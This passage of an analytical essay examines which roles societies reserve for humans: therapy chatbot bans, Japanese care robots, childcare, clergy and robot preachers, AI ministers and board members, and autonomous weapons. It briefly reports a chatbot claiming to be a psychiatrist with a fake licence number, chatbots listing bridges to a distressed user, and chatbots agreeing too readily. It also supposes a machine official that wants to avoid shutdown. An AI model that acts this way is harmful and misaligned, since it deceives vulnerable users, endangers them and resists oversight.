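The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes the Nevada and Utah rules. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) covers the later rules and similar laws in Colorado and Rhode Island. Tennessee's prohibition is the narrowest, since a chatbot can comply by not claiming to be a therapist. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *U.S. states are all over the map* that New York lets chatbots operate if they can detect a user who is heading towards self-harm.

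Illinois can fine an offender up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. In Nevada the penalty is $15,000, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *States crack down on AI for behavioral health care* (2025). But Illinois relies on complaints to find violations, the Daily Herald reports, and a satisfied user has no reason to complain. It is also unclear whether a company could avoid the law by stating that its product isn't therapy.

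In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, under the state's existing rules on practising medicine. It asked the court to stop the company from letting chatbots pose as licensed professionals. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* alleges that one chatbot claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number. This case is easier to judge than ordinary AI support because lying about a licence would be wrong even if the advice were good.

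Supporters of the bans cite both safety and jobs. Some chatbots have given dangerous answers. In one test, when a user who had lost his job asked about tall bridges in New York, several chatbots listed bridges. Better systems could resolve that objection. But IDFPR, the Illinois department that enforces the state's ban, also praised it for "protecting the jobs" of the state's mental health workers, and better chatbots would strengthen that motive.

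### What people do anyway

The American figure of nearly a quarter counts anyone who has used AI for support, and the same article gives a figure of 13% for adolescents. In Britain, a 2025 survey by the government's AI Security Institute found that a third of people had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but fewer than one in ten did so every week. Many users have tried it without depending on it. The head of one mental health app told Newsday that millions of people use such tools and are "not going back". She has an interest in saying so, but the bans give users little reason to stop, since they penalise whoever offers the therapy.

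This use of AI is consistent with polls in which Americans accept AI support in a crisis more readily than an AI psychologist. The laws make a similar distinction. A company that sells the conversation as therapy may be breaking the law, but one that offers a general chatbot without that claim probably isn't.

Some harms of private use may take time to appear. Psychologists worry that chatbots agree with users too readily and may reinforce a delusion or a plan for self-harm. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that people rate AI's words highly but still prefer humans. Ong also fears that people who take every problem to a machine won't learn to handle problems themselves. A therapist is supposed to challenge a client who is wrong, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that a chatbot has done a therapist's job.

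### Care robots in Japan

A shortage of willing workers has not been enough to bring robots into most of Japan's nursing homes. The health ministry expects the country to need about 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022. The government has subsidised care robots for years, and Gates expects Japan to welcome them. Yet in a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 care institutions, only about one in ten had introduced any.

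In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes watching staff at a Japanese nursing home try three robots. Staff gave up a lifting robot within days because wheeling it between rooms took too long and it suited only a few residents. A robotic seal called Paro was popular, but one woman became so attached to it that she would not eat or go to bed without it, and staff had to keep watch. A humanoid called Pepper led exercise sessions, but residents joined in only when a carer stood beside it and copied its movements.

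The robots therefore gave the carers new work, some of which replaced time they would have spent talking to residents. These problems came mostly from the robots' limited abilities. A robot that could lift anyone safely and move itself out of the cupboard would solve several of them. Wright's fieldwork also predates the latest AI. A home short of staff may also struggle to adopt robots because nobody has time to learn to use them. Japan has other remedies for the shortage, and has opened more visas to foreign carers.

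Carers haven't necessarily lost their jobs in homes that adopted robots. The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more care workers, particularly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. This may be partly because well-run homes are better at both buying robots and keeping carers, but the result suggests that robots help carers more than they replace them. For example, a sensor that alerts staff to falls at night can spare a carer her rounds while still leaving her to talk with residents during the day.

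### Childcare and consent

An adult who confides in a chatbot can judge whether it helps and stop if it doesn't. A baby can't do either, so its parents choose for it. They are responsible for that choice, but they also benefit from the free time or the lower bill. Outsiders therefore have a stronger claim to interfere than they do with an adult's therapy. Their objection also isn't purely repugnance in Roth's sense, because the baby is the person most affected and hasn't consented.

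People with dementia fall somewhere in between. A daughter may choose a robot for her father, but he can often show that he dislikes it, and he may have said years earlier what he would want. A baby has no earlier wishes to consult, and its present ones are a poor guide to what is good for it. A toddler, for example, may cry when someone takes a tablet away whether or not the tablet is good for him.

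Good evidence will also be harder to get. From 2001, researchers in Bucharest randomly assigned 136 young children in Romanian orphanages either to foster families or to continued institutional care. On average, the fostered children developed better, both intellectually and in their attachments to adults. This suggests that a stable carer matters a great deal, but it doesn't show whether the carer has to be human. Testing that would require letting machines raise babies for years, which no ethics committee would approve. The performance objection to AI childcare could therefore last long after engineers believed they had met it.

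Adolescents differ because they can open a chatbot without asking anyone. Parents are formally responsible for the choice but may not know about it. Some American lawmakers want to give parents control over how their children use chatbots, while China's ban on virtual relatives for minors applies even if parents approve.

### Where the predictions differ

| Condition | Therapy | Care of the old | Childcare |
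|---|---|---|---|
| Visible benefit to identifiable people | Users who recovered, but also publicised deaths | Residents who can stay at home longer | Little so far |
| Private use | Easy, on a phone | Possible at home, harder in an inspected institution | Easy for parents, harder for nurseries |
| Respectable redescription | Help for people on waiting lists | Independence, and fewer injured carers | Perhaps an educational toy, but hardly a substitute carer |
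| Organised defenders | Licensed professions | Usually weak | Usually weak |
| Shortage of humans | Common | Severe in Japan | Common |
| Competition from elsewhere | Strong, since software crosses borders | Weak | Weak |
| Human as part of the role | Partly | For company more than for lifting | Yes for parents, less clearly for paid carers |

Therapists will probably keep their legally protected title while more and more people turn to chatbots for emotional support. By organising, therapists can protect their licence, but they have little power over what people discuss with a chatbot at home. Comparing chatbot use in Illinois and in similar states without a ban, before and after August 2025, would test this. If use for emotional support fell sharply in Illinois alone and stayed down, private use would be easier to police than experience with the drug trade suggests.

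Elder care will probably open to machines more publicly, one task at a time, because hardly anyone thinks that humans must do the lifting or night-time monitoring. Japan's experience suggests that a shortage of carers will bring in machines only if they save carers' time. Companionship is likely to remain a human role the longest, though a care home that saves staff time on lifting could cut jobs instead of giving residents more conversation.

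If lobbying were the only factor, nurseries would replace their staff before clinics do, but children's inability to consent makes this less likely. That inability isn't one of the seven conditions, but it may belong among them because it gives outsiders a reason to object even when the parents are content. The norm of human childcare is more likely to weaken at home, where parents can already buy cots that automatically rock a crying baby and nobody checks how long they leave them running.

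## Religious office

In the Harvard survey of 940 occupations, Americans opposed automating the work of clergy even more than that of childcare workers. But clergy do at least three kinds of work: a priest, rabbi or imam may perform rites, teach and rule on religious law, and comfort people who are ill or grieving. Machines could take over some of these tasks much more easily than others.

The high score doesn't mean people think AI clergy would do the most damage. *Where in society will AI agents fit?* (Novozhilova, Mays and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,005 Americans in September 2022 about AI replacing people in four jobs. Most opposed AI religious leaders, but respondents thought an AI trial judge was a slightly worse idea. The researchers had expected the reverse, because people tend to see machines as rational and objective. A bad judge can do more harm than a bad preacher, because a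 judge can send people to prison and worshippers are free to leave. But opposition to AI clergy may last longer, because it is hard to say what it would mean to perform some rites better.

### Rites that need the right person

Some religious rites are valid only if someone with the right authority performs them. Under canon 900 of the Catholic Church's Code of Canon Law, only a validly ordained priest can consecrate the bread and wine at Mass, and under canon 965 only a priest can absolve sins in confession. In the Church's view, a machine that said every word correctly would neither consecrate nor absolve. In an emergency anyone can baptise, even a non-Christian, but the one baptising must still be a person who intends to do what the Church does.

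The priest's character doesn't affect validity either. In its dispute with the Donatists, a fourth-century North African movement, the Church held that a sinful priest's sacraments are valid. The rule therefore has almost nothing to do with how well anyone does the job.

The Church has kept such rules even when they caused serious difficulties. In 2022 the diocese of Phoenix, Arizona, announced that one of its priests had for years said "We baptize you" instead of "I baptize you". The diocese treated thousands of baptisms as invalid and asked the people affected to come forward and be baptized properly. The Church has also largely kept its rule on priestly celibacy despite a shortage of priests. Some communities in the Amazon go months without Mass, and in 2019 a meeting of bishops on the region voted 128 to 41 to propose ordaining some married men there. Pope Francis did not adopt the proposal,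 although the Church accepts that it could change the rule.

Jewish law excludes machines for a different reason. According to the Mishnah, a rabbinic law code from about 200 CE, someone who is not obliged to perform a commandment cannot perform it on behalf of others. The rule appears in a passage about blowing the ram's horn at the New Year. A machine has no religious duties, so it can't perform them for anyone else. Rabbis can still be flexible about how people take part. During the lockdowns of 2020, the law committee of Conservative Judaism let rabbis count people who joined by video towards the ten worshippers required for public prayer, but there still had to be ten people.

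Theravada Buddhism has the most explicit rule that monks must be human. At ordination, the monks ask the candidate, "Are you a human being?" The monastic code traces the question to a serpent spirit that took human form and became a monk. After its roommate saw its true shape while it slept, the Buddha ruled that such beings could not be ordained, though nobody had complained about the serpent's work as a monk.

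Hindu practice varies. In many South Indian temples, ritual texts called the Agamas allow only initiated priests to touch the consecrated image. India's Supreme Court noted in a 1972 judgment about temple priests that, under these texts, anyone else's touch defiles the image. Festivals can be less strict. In 2017 a company in Pune built a robotic arm that waved a lamp before an image of the god Ganesh.

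### Rulings on religious law

Accuracy matters more when believers want a question answered. A Jew may ask whether a pan is still kosher after milk has spilled into it, and a Muslim may ask whether a particular mortgage counts as charging interest. An AI system that had mastered the legal literature might answer better than the nearest scholar.

Who gives the answer also matters in both traditions. In a story in the Talmud, Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether an oven can become ritually impure. A voice from heaven declares that he is right. Rabbi Joshua replies that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands. If a voice from heaven can't overrule the scholars, a very accurate machine probably can't either.

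A fatwa is an opinion on Islamic law from a qualified scholar, called a mufti, and it usually doesn't bind the person who asked. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Nawawi required a mufti to be a learned, trustworthy Muslim who is legally accountable for his or her own acts. He accepted women and slaves as muftis, so the requirement was not about social rank. A machine might have the learning, but it cannot be accountable in his sense.

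Muslim institutions have nonetheless begun to automate answers to simpler questions. Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched a "Virtual Ifta" service in 2019 to answer common questions about prayer. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues fatwas, accepts AI as an aid to muftis but not as a replacement for them.

These rules protect the mufti's title better than his work. A Muslim who wants to know whether an injection breaks the Ramadan fast can ask a chatbot and act on the answer. If the answer is correct, that person may see little reason to ask a mufti next time. A Catholic who wants absolution, by contrast, has to find a priest, because anyone who accepts the Church's teaching would consider a chatbot's absolution invalid.

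### Robot preachers in Kyoto and Singapore

Most traditions have no such validity rules for sermons, so researchers can test whether a machine preaches as well as a human. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) reports two field studies and an online experiment.

The first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where an android called Mindar has preached since 2019. Mindar resembles the Buddhist deity of mercy and delivers a 25-minute sermon on the Heart Sutra. The researchers surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher, gave each 1,000 yen (about $8), and invited them to donate some of it to the temple. Of those who heard the human, 80% donated, compared with 68% of those who heard Mindar.

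Visitors chose which building to enter, and 39% of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62% of the human preacher's. The sermons also differed. The gap in donations remained after the researchers controlled for belief and earlier donations, but other differences could still explain it.

The second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, dealt with most of these problems. A robot preached on some randomly chosen days and a human on the others, both using the same text from the *Tao Te Ching*. The 239 visitors each received five Singapore dollars, and those who heard the robot gave the temple about 27% less of this money than those who heard the human. They were also less willing to hand out flyers and slightly less willing to pass on the sermon's message. They rated the temple itself 0.8 points less credible on a five-point scale. The researchers randomised by day over only two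 weeks, so a few unusual days could have affected the result.

In the online experiment, 274 American Christians read the same sermon. Some were told that a preacher had written it, and others that an AI program had. The participants then imagined hearing it at their own place of worship and rated several statements from 1 to 10.

| Average rating | Told a human wrote it | Told AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
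| Own religious commitment | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Author's credibility | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Author's likability | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| Author's capacity to think and feel | 8.6 | 3.3 |

Jackson and colleagues explain these results with a theory about how people decide whom to learn from. If someone tells you that a blue mushroom is safe, you have more reason to believe them after watching them eat one. Fasting, celibacy and poverty can similarly be evidence that a preacher is sincere, because a preacher who did not believe would have little reason to accept them.

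Suppose that 50 of 100 preachers are sincere, and that 45 of the sincere ones but only five of the insincere ones would take a vow of poverty. A listener can then be 90% confident that a preacher who has taken the vow is sincere. A robot gives up nothing by living in poverty, and it would deliver the same sermon whether or not anyone believed it, so its preaching is hardly any evidence that anyone does.

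The Kyoto results fit this account. Among visitors who considered human preachers highly credible, those who heard Mindar were much less likely to donate, but there was no detectable difference among visitors who thought less of human preachers. The theory also explains why a priest's credibility can matter for preaching but not for sacraments. A priest whom everybody knows to be a hypocrite can say a valid Mass, but his sermon on honesty will probably be unconvincing.

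Jackson and colleagues doubt that robots can become credible as long as people see them as having less of a mind than humans. That perception may change, since people told that an AI has become more intelligent also tend to credit it with better motives. People who saw robots and AI as more human-like already found the automated preachers more credible, though still less credible than human ones. Mindar gave a fixed performance, and the studies did not test an AI that could talk with worshippers about their own lives.

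### What the Vatican objects to

The Catholic Church has set out its objections in unusual detail in *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note by two Vatican departments that Pope Francis approved. The note argues that only a human can be a moral agent and that no AI can truly feel empathy. A footnote adds that even an artificial general intelligence that appeared truly intelligent would "remain functional in nature". This is an objection of principle, made before any such machine exists. The note also warns that people who turn to AI for the fulfilment they should seek in God risk idolatry, and that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it appears to speak.

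Pope Leo XIV developed the argument in his May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he wrote that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from the inside what love or responsibility means. He quoted this passage to a group of AI scientists on 30 October (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He also told them that giving AI legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity" (as translated in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). This is close to the case for human judges, which also depends on having a person who can answer for the decision.

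In February 2026, Pope Leo XIV urged priests to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI (*Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, 2026). He said that the brain, like a muscle, weakens without exercise, and that AI "will never be able to share faith" (PhilSTAR Life, *Pope Leo XIV asks priests not to use AI when writing homilies*, 2026). Both reasons would apply even if AI wrote good homilies. But he was giving advice, and a Mass is still valid if the priest wrote the homily with AI.

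### What clergy and believers do

American congregations have adopted AI slowly, but mostly for reasons other than religious conviction. Studying Congregations' *Where AI Meets the Holy Spirit* (2026) reports a survey of about 6,000 congregational leaders. About two-thirds said their congregation never used generative AI, and for most of these the subject hadn't come up. When a smaller group explained their views in their own words, theological objections were the least common reason for not using AI, far behind environmental and ethical ones. These answers covered every kind of AI use, so they are weak evidence of whether the same leaders would accept an AI preacher.

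The survey also found that small congregations used AI less than large ones. Among congregations with 50 or fewer worshippers, 79% used no AI, compared with 24% of those with more than 250. Small congregations are the least likely to be able to afford a full-time minister, so this is evidence against the idea that AI is adopted first where people are in short supply. Larger congregations may have more staff who already know how to use it.

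Americans are divided over whether pastors should use AI to help prepare sermons (Foley, 2026, *Americans split on pastors using AI*). If the credibility theory is right, a pastor who secretly uses AI loses no credibility unless someone finds out, because listeners judge the person they see in the pulpit. AI could therefore write many sermons before it openly delivers any.

Believers are also consulting AI themselves. Boulware (2026), in *Survey*, reports that one in three Americans trust AI as much as a pastor, and that growing numbers ask chatbots for spiritual guidance. Nearly half of practising Christians would trust AI to support their spiritual growth, according to Christianity Daily's *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI*. Practising Christians use AI more often than their pastors do and want their pastors' guidance about it, but only about 12% of pastors feel equipped to give any.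 Most people in both groups worry about AI replacing God but use it anyway, according to Christian Daily International's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*.

Pastors' most common complaint about AI may be one that engineers can fix. In research by the polling firm Barna, 94% of Protestant pastors were concerned that AI could misinterpret Scripture, as were 83% of practising Christians and 74% of American adults, according to Christianity Daily's *94% of Pastors Worry AI May Misinterpret the Bible, Study Finds*. Pastors have jobs to protect, but most people in the other groups were worried too, so self-interest can't explain most of the concern. Mbah reports in *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* that most pastors do not want AI to avoid difficult theological questions altogether. That fits better with an objection to AI's performance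 than with a belief that machines should not discuss God.

### Human rites with fewer worshippers

Rules about valid rites are the firmest human-only norms among the roles considered so far. Advances in AI do not weaken them, and people cannot avoid them by using AI privately, because a believer who accepts the rule gains nothing from an invalid rite. Religious leaders may also believe they have no authority to change such rules. Pope John Paul II declared in 1994 that the Catholic Church had no authority to ordain women, so it is unlikely to ordain software either.

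Rites that require clergy can also keep humans in the other parts of the job. Only a priest can anoint the sick, so a dying Catholic who wants the sacrament also gets a human visitor, who may stay for an hour to talk. A chaplain who offers only conversation is easier to replace with AI. Illinois's ban on AI therapy does not protect that chaplain's job, because it exempts religious counselling.

But a validity rule binds only people who accept the authority behind it. In the sixteenth century, Protestant reformers rejected most of the Catholic sacraments and the idea that worship needs a priest to offer a sacrifice. Within a few decades much of northern Europe had followed them, although the Catholic rule had not changed. Believers who come to prefer an AI guide could also leave, by joining a group with looser rules or staying at home.

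The office could also shrink without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a priest works 50 hours a week, 10 of them on rites and 40 on sermons, classes and counselling. If machines took over everything but the rites, one priest could perform the rites for five parishes. Every Mass would still have a human celebrant, but the Church would need only a fifth as many priests, and parishioners would get most of their religious advice from software.

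It is uncertain whether attendance would also fall. Jackson and colleagues warn that automated preaching could speed up religious decline, and the lower ratings for the Singapore temple suggest that an institution can damage its credibility by using a robot. But practising Christians use AI more than most Americans do, so using it has evidently not stopped all of them from attending church. Some may bring better questions to church because they have already asked a chatbot the simple ones.

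The forecast about rites would be wrong if, for example, the Vatican recognised a machine's absolution or Theravada monks ordained a robot. The forecast about attendance is harder to test, since people who are already attending less often may be the ones who turn to a chatbot. Researchers would need to follow regular worshippers from before they first asked a chatbot for spiritual advice, and compare them with similar worshippers who never did.

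## Political office and the use of force

Citizens have to obey laws even if they voted against the people who made them, whereas worshippers who dislike a robot preacher can leave. People who want to keep machines out of political office therefore tend to argue about who has the right to rule, as well as who would rule well.

### The argument for human office

The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody has authority over other people unless the governed have authorised it.
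2. A representative must also answer to them for what she does in office.
3. Only someone who shares the consequences of a decision can answer for it.

A machine doesn't pay taxes, fall ill or go to prison, so anyone who accepts all three premises will conclude that it can't hold office, however wise its laws. The first two premises, about authorisation and accountability, are familiar from democratic theory. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin treats these as two different accounts of what makes someone a representative. The third, that lawmakers must live under their own laws, is older. Federalist No. 57, a 1788 essay defending the American constitution, argued that members of the House of Representatives could "make no law which will not have its full operation on themselves".

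The first premise does not exclude machines, because voters could authorise one in a referendum. It would be less clear what they had authorised, because if the developer replaced the model a month later, they would have a ruler they had never chosen. But a law could prohibit changes to the model or require a new vote on each version.

The second premise is harder for a machine to meet. An official who answers to voters has to explain her decisions and can lose her job. A machine can also explain its decisions, and voters could have it switched off. But a senator who wants to keep her seat thinks about the next election before she votes, while a machine that doesn't mind removal has no such motive. Developers could train a machine to want to stay in office, but few people would feel safer with a powerful machine that wanted to avoid being switched off.

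The third premise would also count against many human officials, because they often escape the consequences of their decisions. A minister who closes a village hospital may live ten minutes from a better one, and an 80-year-old legislator will not see most effects of a pension reform. Defenders can reply that officials still share some consequences, since they live under the same criminal law and have children and neighbours. But if a partial share is enough, lawmakers might create a substitute, such as making the company that runs the machine pay for the machine's mistakes.

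A better argument for human office is that citizens should govern one another as equals. Aristotle described citizens as people who rule and are ruled in turn. A voter who dislikes the mayor can stand against her, and a mayor who loses returns to living under someone else's rules. A machine would govern without ever being governed in turn. This is an objection in principle, but it will persuade only people who see office as something citizens share. Someone whose rubbish has gone uncollected may see office as a service and want whichever provider is best.

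### Machines with official titles

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI system a political title. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, an assistant on the government's online services portal, as minister for public procurement, and promised tenders free of corruption. Albania's constitution allows only people who could stand for parliament to become ministers, so the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister.

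More than a year later, Diella still did not decide who won contracts. It presented a new system of centralised purchasing on 17 November 2026 (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). In his speech at the event, which Albania's Media and Information Agency published in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. Diella would collect each bidder's records from more than 40 public registers, which would spare firms the paperwork. It would also oversee the writing of technical specifications, the setting of price limits and the evaluation of bids, but Rama said it was still preparing for this work. The agency adds that humans will continue to make the decisions. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (24 Orë) reports that a second assistant, Gjoni,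 is to join Diella.

*Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella, Albania's AI minister, a smokescreen for embezzlement. 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* reports, citing the journalists' network OCCRP, that the state agency that created Diella is under investigation for rigging tenders. The investigation does not establish guilt. But even if the system itself were free of corruption, people would still have to build it and choose its data, and a corrupt official could interfere at that stage.

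In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member. SKAI's vote can change a decision only when the human directors are closely divided, and the state, which owns the fund, can replace the board. Kazakhstan's general company law also reserves board seats for natural persons (human beings, not companies), so the legal force of SKAI's vote is doubtful unless the fund's special rules override that law.

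Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and promised that VIC, a chatbot he had built with OpenAI's technology, would make the decisions while he held the office and carried them out. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that software could not stand for office, but Miller was the one on the ballot, and he was eligible. OpenAI then shut VIC down for breaking its rules on political campaigning. Miller received about 3% of the vote. If he had been elected, a company in California could have removed the city's real decision-maker by closing an account.

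### Laws that require a natural person

Most rules that keep machines out of office were written for other purposes. The American constitution requires a member of the House to be a person at least 25 years old who has been a citizen for seven years. The framers meant to exclude young people and foreigners, but the rule also excludes software. Company law is often more explicit, because a company can be a legal person and might try to sit on another company's board. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person. Germany requires the same of a public company's management board, while Britain requires at least one director to be a natural person.

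Some American states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient, barring them from serving as company officers, directors or managers, and making owners or developers responsible for harm the systems cause. Legislators in Missouri introduced a similar bill the same year.

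The rule on responsibility is the most practical part of such bills. If an AI system could be a director, a company might blame it for a fraud, and a court would have nobody to imprison and perhaps no money to seize. This would be a problem even if the system managed companies very well. But the bills regulate only who holds the title, so they would not stop a human director from voting as a chatbot advised, just as Wyoming's rules did not stop Miller from running for office.

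### Surveys on replacing legislators

The best-known survey on AI legislators seems to show that many people would accept them. In 2021, Spain's IE University asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data, as NBC Washington describes the question. IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reports 51% support in Europe. Opinion varied widely between countries, according to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) and Mobiinside.

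| Country | Majority view |
|---|---|
| China | 75% in favour |
| Spain | 66% in favour |
| Italy | 59% in favour |
| Estonia | 56% in favour |
| Germany | 54% opposed |
| Netherlands | 56% opposed |
| United States | 60% opposed |
| Britain | 69% opposed |

The question combined two proposals, so someone who only wanted fewer politicians could have said yes. It also concerned only some of the seats. With about 250 respondents per country, each national figure could be off by about six percentage points, so the results for Estonia, Germany and the Netherlands are too close to call. More than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported the idea, while most of those over 55 opposed it.

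Two years earlier, the same university found that only a quarter of Europeans wanted AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians (World Economic Forum, *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*, 2019). The change in the survey question's wording probably explains much of the apparent rise, since opinion is unlikely to have doubled in two years.

People are less willing to accept AI control when a question distinguishes it from AI help. In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) studied attitudes to AI in parliament in Britain and Japan. According to *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, people in both countries were open to legislators using AI as a tool but strongly resisted letting it make the decisions. Friis and Riley found the same pattern across occupations.

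The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that runs international surveys on AI, got a more favourable answer to a different question. In one round, 36.6% of 1,103 participants from 69 countries agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The organisation warns that its participants do not represent any country's population. The question is also about performance, and someone can believe that AI would make better decisions and still deny that it has any right to make them.

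### Distrust of politicians

If people want human politicians mainly because they expect them to govern well, distrust of politicians should weaken the norm of reserving political office for humans. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports low trust in institutions and high confidence in chatbots across surveys of about 4,000 people. In a later report, quoted by CleanTechnica (2026), 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above AI.

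But trusting a chatbot as an adviser is different from accepting it as a ruler. A user can ignore its bad advice, and it has no power to tax her. Her trust comes from conversations about matters such as recipes and minor ailments, which gave it no reason to favour one group of citizens over another.

Distrust also does not explain the differences between countries. Chinese respondents gave the AI legislators the most support, although people in China usually express high trust in their government in surveys. They may have understood the question differently, because they do not directly elect their national legislature. Their support could also reflect enthusiasm for technology or caution about what to tell a pollster.

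A better test would ask people to choose between an AI and a named politician they admire, then between the same AI and a named politician they despise. People who choose the AI both times have given up the norm that political office should be reserved for humans, while those who choose it only over the politician they despise are rejecting that politician and might still prefer a better human candidate.

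Distrust may still lead governments to use machines for some tasks without changing who holds office. Rama justified Diella as a remedy for corruption, and a similar redescription in respectable terms helped life insurance gain acceptance. This justification should work best for tasks such as checking bids, where citizens want an impartial result and few care who produces it. Even there, distrust may shift to whoever controls the machine. The report that CleanTechnica quotes also found that people distrust the companies that build AI tools, and giving power to a tool gives some to the company that built it.

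### Killing as a separate decision

The argument from representation gives little reason to reserve the decision to kill in war for humans, because the person a soldier aims at never authorised that soldier or his government. People who want to reserve it most often appeal to dignity instead.

Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that killing is less wrong if someone has recognised the target as a human being and judged that the death is necessary. A machine fires when sensor readings match a pattern, which in their view reduces the person to an object to be sorted. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they have neither morality nor mortality. His objection would still apply if the machines aimed more accurately. Human soldiers can also refuse an order to fire,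 which can spare the victim and limit a ruler's power.

The reply to the dignity argument is that autonomous weapons might kill fewer people. A 2018 American government paper, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Machines also do not panic or take revenge. Human warfare already falls well short of the dignity argument's ideal, since an artillery crew may never see the people it kills. A family that survived because a weapon aimed more accurately would be unlikely to object that no human had deliberated about them.

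This makes the choice a tragic trade-off between saving lives and the manner in which people are killed. The choice also depends on how often armies use the weapons. Suppose 100 strikes with human operators kill 10 civilians and 100 autonomous strikes kill 6. If cheap machines led an army to carry out 200 autonomous strikes instead of 100 with human operators, 12 civilians would die instead of 10. The reply that autonomous weapons would reduce deaths therefore needs evidence about whole wars, which tests of single weapons can't provide.

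American policy keeps a human responsible for the use of force without requiring a human to choose each target. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes three kinds of weapon by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. A person can watch a supervised weapon's attack and stop it. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, last updated in 2023, allows all three, subject to tests and reviews by senior officials. A deputy secretary can waive the senior review in an urgent case. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a commander can exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to release the weapon. The Pentagon also expects anyone who authorises, directs or operates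 such weapons to follow the law of war.

Even this rule may change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive in June 2026. The same month, a Senate committee approved a draft law that would require human operators to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and would forbid AI from making any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft also urges the military to make the most of the technology, and Congress may not pass it. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had taken coercive measures against Anthropic, which refused contract changes that would have removed limits on using its models in fully autonomous weapons. A supplier can therefore defend a human-only norm for a while, but in this case the buyer is a government with the power to coerce it.

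### Whether rivalry erodes the norm fastest

Child labour lasted longer where mills could move to states that allowed it. If competition weakens human-only norms in the same way, military rivalry between countries should erode them fastest, because a country can lose far more in a war than a state loses when a mill moves away.

Government statements fit this prediction. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop fully autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Such weapons could keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to a human operator. Human approval also takes time. An operator who needs 30 seconds to approve each target can approve 120 an hour. If a swarm of drones finds 1,000 targets in that hour, the operator must either let most of them go or spend less than four seconds on each. An army whose rival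 has dropped the approval step will feel pressure to do the same.

International talks have followed the same pattern. On 21 November 2026, a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed beginning formal negotiations, but the proposal failed. The countries met under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

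Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The states that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most of the 98 have no such weapons to give up, so their support is weak evidence of how they would behave if they had them.

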